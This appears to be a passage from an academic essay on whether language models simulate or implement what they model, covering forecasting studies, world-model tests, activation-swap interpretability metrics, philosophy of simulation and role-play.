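In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) make a related argument about simulations of whole societies. Two rulers with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way, so the rulers give the right answers without explaining how people multiply. Zhao and colleagues accept that such a model can be good enough for prediction when researchers can check it against outcomes. A new intervention has no outcomes to check yet, and they argue that only a plausible mechanism then gives a reason to trust the result.

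Forecasters can still have good reasons to trust a model without knowing its mechanism. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is bewildered by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, but points out that nobody has to talk to people to predict an election. An election forecast predicts a definite future event, while a poll is supposed to measure what people think now. A model that has never simulated a voter might therefore be fine for forecasting elections but useless for measuring current opinion.

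*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides strong evidence for this reply. Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economics experiments and asked for the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. For a yes-no question with evenly split answers, that error is less than 3 percentage points. The models' uncertainty ranges were also about right.

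By Simmons's definition, a forecast of this kind could at most simulate the experiment, with its result as the endogenous variable. It doesn't simulate the participants, because no output corresponds to any participant's answer. This hardly matters to someone who only needs the size of the effect.

Vivalt's experiments were new but mostly of familiar kinds, so the results don't refute Zhao and colleagues. A model's success in predicting the effects of past interventions is a reason to trust its prediction for a similar one, but a weaker reason the more the new intervention differs from them. A more realistic mechanism also doesn't always give better predictions. In Li and Ji's human data, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. The prompt that gave GPT-4o-mini its most accurate treatment effects overall also raised this correlation to 0.75, further from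 the human figure than any other prompt for which they report it.

Researchers who can collect some human data can combine it with a language model's predictions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies ways to do this. In a simple version, researchers collect predictions for a large group and real answers from a small random part of it, then use the real answers to estimate and remove the predictions' average error. If the model predicts 47.5 per cent support under wording B and support in the small sample is 7.5 points higher than predicted, the corrected estimate is 55 per cent. The method doesn't require the model to pass any test of simulation. But the predictions make the estimate more precise only if they help to tell supporters from opponents. A model that gives everyone the same 47.5 per cent chance of support adds no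 information to the small sample.

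## What a passed test shows about the model

If a language model passes the per-intervention test with a small tolerance, someone might conclude that it behaves like the referent, that it works like the referent, or even that it is such a system itself. Simple addition helps separate these claims because everyone agrees on the right answers.

Let the referent be a shop clerk who adds three whole numbers from 1 to 10. The clerk adds the first two, writes the subtotal on a pad and then adds the third:

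$$S = x + y, \qquad T = S + z.$$

Three simulators give the right total every time. The first is a lookup table with 1,000 rows, one for each possible question. The second is a calculator program that works out $S$, stores it in a memory cell and adds $z$. The third is a language model that receives prompts such as "3 + 5 + 4 =".

The weakest claim is *mimicry*, that the outputs resemble the clerk's. This is very easy if the observer only checks how often each total occurs. With random questions, 16 and 17 are the most common totals, at 7.5 per cent each. A random-number generator that printed totals at the right rates, without using the questions, would meet Simmons's averaged condition.

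*Simulation* in the stricter sense requires the output to change as the clerk's would when somebody interferes. If somebody changes one of the three numbers, the random-number generator fails and the other three systems pass. Somebody could also cross out the subtotal on the pad and write 10. The observer can describe this in a prompt to the language model, but the table has no row for it. Adding 19,000 rows, one for each pairing of a question with a subtotal from 2 to 20, would cover these changes. In general, a big enough table can pass any test with a finite list of prompts.

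The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that real language models do not work this way, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. A table for adding three numbers of up to ten digits would need about $10^{30}$ rows, so a language model that reliably adds such numbers must be doing something other than looking up answers.

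A stronger claim is that the system's internal states carry out the same causal steps as the referent. Overwriting the calculator's memory cell with 10 changes its answer to 10 + $z$, just as overwriting the subtotal on the clerk's pad would. The table contains nothing that corresponds to a subtotal. The language model's answers alone can't show whether its internal states carry out the same steps.

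The last claim is that the system is an *instance* of the referent, and whether this is true depends on the referent. All three systems are instances of "something that adds", because a correct answer from a machine is as good a sum as one from a person, but none of them is an instance of a human clerk.

| | Lookup table | Calculator program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
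| Responds to a changed number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to a changed subtotal | Only with extra rows | Only with an extra input | If it follows the prompt |
| Forms a subtotal internally | No | Yes | Unknown without looking inside |
| Is something that adds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a clerk | No | No | No |

### Why the definition stops at the output

Simmons's condition can support only claims about behaviour. His description of a language model does not include the network that computes the probabilities among its variables, so a lookup table with the same probabilities and sampler would count as the same simulator.

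This fits the purpose of the definition, since most observers see only text. It also lets people test models whose inner workings the provider keeps private. But the test can't support conclusions about how the model gets its answers. Geiger and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits a causal model with an arrow directly from input to output. They discuss LIME, a popular method that explains a complicated AI model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour near a particular input. LIME gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically but work differently. Its developers present this as an advantage, but Geiger and colleagues conclude that such a method reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

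A partial exception arises when the language model writes out its working. If it writes "3 + 5 = 8, 8 + 4 = 12", the subtotal is a token in the output, and every later token may depend on it. An observer who can edit the reply could change the subtotal from 8 to 10 and let the model continue from there. If the model then writes 14, the written subtotal affects the answer, but if it still writes 12, the answer didn't come from that subtotal. Simmons's framework allows this experiment, but the final condition doesn't use it.

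### Testing for a world model from the outside

Behavioural tests can also check more than a model's answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues propose a way to test whether a model that generates sequences keeps track of the situation those sequences describe. They represent the situation as a finite-state automaton, the kind of machine Putnam used in his argument about rocks.

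Partway through one of the clerk's sums, the state is the total so far. "3 + 5" and "6 + 2" both lead to 8, so any continuation that is correct after one is correct after the other. "3 + 5" and "3 + 6" lead to different states, 8 and 9, so some continuations, such as "+ 4 = 12", are correct after the first but not the second.

The compression test takes pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, and counts an error if the model accepts a continuation after one but not the other. The distinction test takes pairs that lead to different states. It compares the continuations that separate the two states, called the Myhill-Nerode boundary, with those that separate them according to the model. For example, ten continuations are correct after a subtotal of 8 but not after 9, from "+ 1 = 9" to "+ 10 = 18". If the model accepts nine of them only after 8, but wrongly accepts "+ 7 = 15" after both,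 its *boundary recall* is 0.9. *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tester must choose a cut-off for what counts as accepting one.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to navigation, game playing and logic puzzles, and found that the models' implied worlds were much less coherent than their ordinary performance suggested.

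The compression test catches errors that Simmons's averaged condition misses. Suppose a language model treats "3 + 5" as 9 and "3 + 6" as 8. An observer who uses both prompts equally often will see every total at the right rate, but the model fails the test because it treats "3 + 5" and "6 + 2" differently. But the test is useless for a simulated coin. Both sides are legitimate continuations of "the coin landed on", so a model that gives heads 90 per cent of the time passes with any cut-off below 10 per cent. The tester also needs to know the true automaton, which seems infeasible when the simulated system is a voter.

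Neither test settles what happens inside the model, since a complete and correct lookup table would pass both.

### Swapping activations

To find out whether the language model forms a subtotal, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a probe trained to read the subtotal from these activations can succeed even if they have no effect on the answer.

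The paper recommends an interchange intervention, or activation swap, and illustrates it with a network that adds three integers. Researchers run the network on a "source" question and save the activations at some location. Then they run it on a "base" question, replace the activations at the same location with the saved ones, and let the network finish.

Take 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 7 + 1 + 5 as the source. If a location holds the subtotal, the swap should replace 2 + 3 with 7 + 1, so the network should answer 8 + 4 = 12. This is the correct answer to neither question. The other possible answers are informative too:

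| What the location holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| $x$ | 14 |
| $y$ | 7 |
| $z$ | 10 |
| $x + y$ | 12 |
| $x + z$ | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 8 |
| The full total | 13 |

An answer of 12 could still mean either that the location holds the subtotal 8, or that it holds 7 and 1 separately and the model adds them later. To distinguish these, researchers can try swapping smaller parts of the location. If swapping one part alone gives 14, that would mean the part holds $x$ separately.

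*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses this task with numbers from 1 to 10 and the language model GPT-2 small, trained to do the sums. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: that the network has added nothing yet, that it has added one of the three possible pairs, or that it has added all three numbers.

A single swap proves little, so researchers try many pairs of questions and report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same question, this is the share of sums the network gets right. With different questions, some swaps still succeed by luck. Pasting into a location that does nothing gives the predicted answer whenever the two questions have the same subtotal, which is 6.7 per cent of the time for random questions.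 Pasting into a location that holds only $x$ succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It makes sense to report these baselines next to the score.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in a distinct group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. Researchers could not match these steps to sets of neurons, but they could match them to coordinates of a rotated activation space, where each coordinate mixes several neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a learned rotation of this kind on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months. A model could find the month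 six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting 14 to February, or by going round the calendar directly. Both methods give the same answers, so a behavioural test would not distinguish them.

Knowing a model's internal steps is useful mainly because it helps predict what the model will do with new inputs. A child who has learned to compare pairs in general should be able to compare arrows as well as faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which the location of a causal variable helped predict whether a language model could still tell if a price lay between two limits after the currency changed. A good score on the original questions might not have shown this.

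They accept a very permissive definition of implementation, under which a system implements an algorithm if some allowed redescription of its states makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of it. The non-linear representation dilemma shows that almost any algorithm fits if every redescription is allowed. They answer that, for a good explanation, the redescription should also be close enough to how the system works to predict new cases. This seems sensible, but researchers who claim that two systems share the "same causal steps" then have to say which redescriptions they allowed.

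### How far to trust the scores

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores like these can be used to distinguish correct explanations from wrong ones. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with known explanations. One system is a simulation of individual gas particles, which the gas laws explain. Others include predators and prey, a transistor circuit, an old computer processor and a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) compiled from a known program. For each system, they also made wrong explanations by altering the model, the mapping or the conditions. They then computed more than thirty scores and looked for any that were at most 0.10 for correct explanations and at least 0.15 for wrong ones.

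Scores based on causal abstraction were best at telling the two apart. Scores that compared only outputs or their distributions did worse, and Simmons's averaged condition is this kind of comparison.

Six further experiments used errors that are invisible in normal operation. In one, the real system doubles its input to get $m$ and then adds 3, so the output is $2x + 3$. The wrong explanation has

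$$m = 3x, \qquad \text{output} = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3,$$

which is also $2x + 3$. No change to $x$ can reveal the error. Setting $m$ to 6 does, because the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

Méloux and colleagues propose a score called the causal abstraction error. It is the average distance between the two routes from an intervention to a result:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\,d\big(M_H(\omega(i)),\ \tau(M_L(i))\big)\Big].$$

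The score also includes a *faithfulness test*, which disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter.

| Error in the explanation | Swap accuracy | CAE without the faithfulness test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a hidden influence | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Ignores a backup path | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | Missed | Caught | Caught |
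| Includes a link that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong rule for values that never normally occur | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Leaves out a real link | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Swap accuracy caught only two of the six errors, so a perfect score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Missing the wrong intermediate value is arguably harmless when researchers study a neural network, since $3x$ is $2x$ in different units and activations have no inherent units. The results for the last two rows are surprising. By the standard definition, a swap pastes in only values from real runs, so it should miss a wrong rule for values that never occur. It should catch a missing link, because pasting in another value of $m$ changes the system's output but not the explanation's. Méloux and colleagues may have used a slightly different version of the score, but the standard version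 would also catch two of the six errors.

The evidence for the new score is good but narrow. The same team designed both the score and the errors used to test it. The faithfulness test made a difference in the two experiments designed to require it, but eight of the ten benchmark systems have no left-out parts for it to disturb. All of the high-level explanations are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't cover chance outcomes such as a coin flip or a survey respondent's answer. Méloux and colleagues also say that someone could still make a mapping complicated enough to pass.

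Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the errors, but rare errors required more. In an experiment with transformers that rank the items in a list, the wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest. This was rarer in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. Rare errors are also hard to detect in tests of behaviour, where an observer needs about 300 random prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 prompt in 100.

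### Simulating a thing and being one

Even a perfect match between the internal steps of the simulator and the referent would not settle whether the simulator is an instance of the referent. Simmons's note cites older works by philosophers and scientists on the differences between simulation and implementation, but does not describe their arguments.

The best-known argument is in John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but writes fluent-looking answers by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person still doesn't understand the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce real understanding.

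In 1989, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee drew a similar line for artificial life between simulations, which represent living things in symbols, and realizations, which are material systems that do what living things do. In an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett gave a different reason why nobody can make a computer that feels pain. He argued that the ordinary idea of pain is incoherent, so nothing could have all the features people expect of it.

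David Chalmers replied to arguments like Searle's by distinguishing two kinds of property. Some, like being wet, depend on what a thing is made of, so a simulated storm isn't wet. Others depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, so anything with the same causal organization has them too. Chalmers thinks having a mind is a property of the second kind, which Searle denies. Adding is clearly of the second kind, so the calculator program really adds, although it doesn't become a clerk.

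Simmons's definition captures none of these differences. Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a kind of causal abstraction, and Simmons defines simulation in almost the same way. Simmons adds that the abstract model is somebody's model of something else, and that this person chooses the prompts and reads the results. Simmons credits Barbara Webb's 1991 paper "Do Computer Simulations Really Cognize?" with a particularly clear statement of the idea that simulation involves an observer.

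But an observer can be involved with the real thing too. Suppose the simulator is an ordinary coin, the "prompt" is an instruction to the person who tosses it, and the observer reads the side that lands up. The coin meets the condition perfectly, so by Simmons's definition it simulates a coin. This isn't a flaw in the definition, but it means the definition can't be used to show whether a language model is merely simulating something or doing more than that. The note's background assumptions include a difference between simulating something and being it, and the test gives the same result whichever side of the dispute is right.

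### What the test makes precise about role-play

Simmons suggests that the definition makes precise the idea that language models play roles, though it does so for only one part of that idea. The character is the referent, the audience's expectations are the observer's causal model, and the performance succeeds if the model's replies match those expectations, even when someone changes the character's circumstances.

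The test checks for successful role-play rather than role-play in general. An actor who plays Hamlet terribly is still playing Hamlet, but fails the test. A real detective who answers questions honestly would pass the test for a detective without playing anyone.

The definition also doesn't require a character to persist across turns, because scoring each turn separately can miss a change of character between them. An observer can test for persistence by modeling the whole conversation. In twenty questions, for instance, the observer's model of a human player would have an exogenous variable for the chosen object, and every answer would depend on it. If two objects still fit all the answers and a language model picks between them at random, two regenerated replies will disagree half the time, whereas a human player's replies would always agree. The test can detect this difference only if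 the observer thinks to check for it.

It is harder to tell whether the model is doing anything besides playing the role. Suppose an observer asks a language model to play a careless clerk who gets one sum in ten wrong. One network might add badly and make errors at that rate, while another might work out every total correctly and then change one in ten to a wrong answer. If their errors follow the same pattern, both simulate the clerk equally well, but only the second resembles an actor who knows the right answer when giving a wrong one.

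Researchers could try to tell them apart by examining the network's activations. Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate why a language model uses a plural verb with a singular subject. Researchers check whether the model's activations encode the subject as plural, then shift them towards singular. If the verb changes too, the error probably came from a mistaken internal representation. For the careless clerk, researchers could look for the correct total in the activations when the model gives a wrong answer, then swap activations to check whether the network uses that total. Finding that it does would be evidence that the network works out the right answer before it writes the wrong one. It would not show that the network has beliefs or intentions of its own, as a human actor does.
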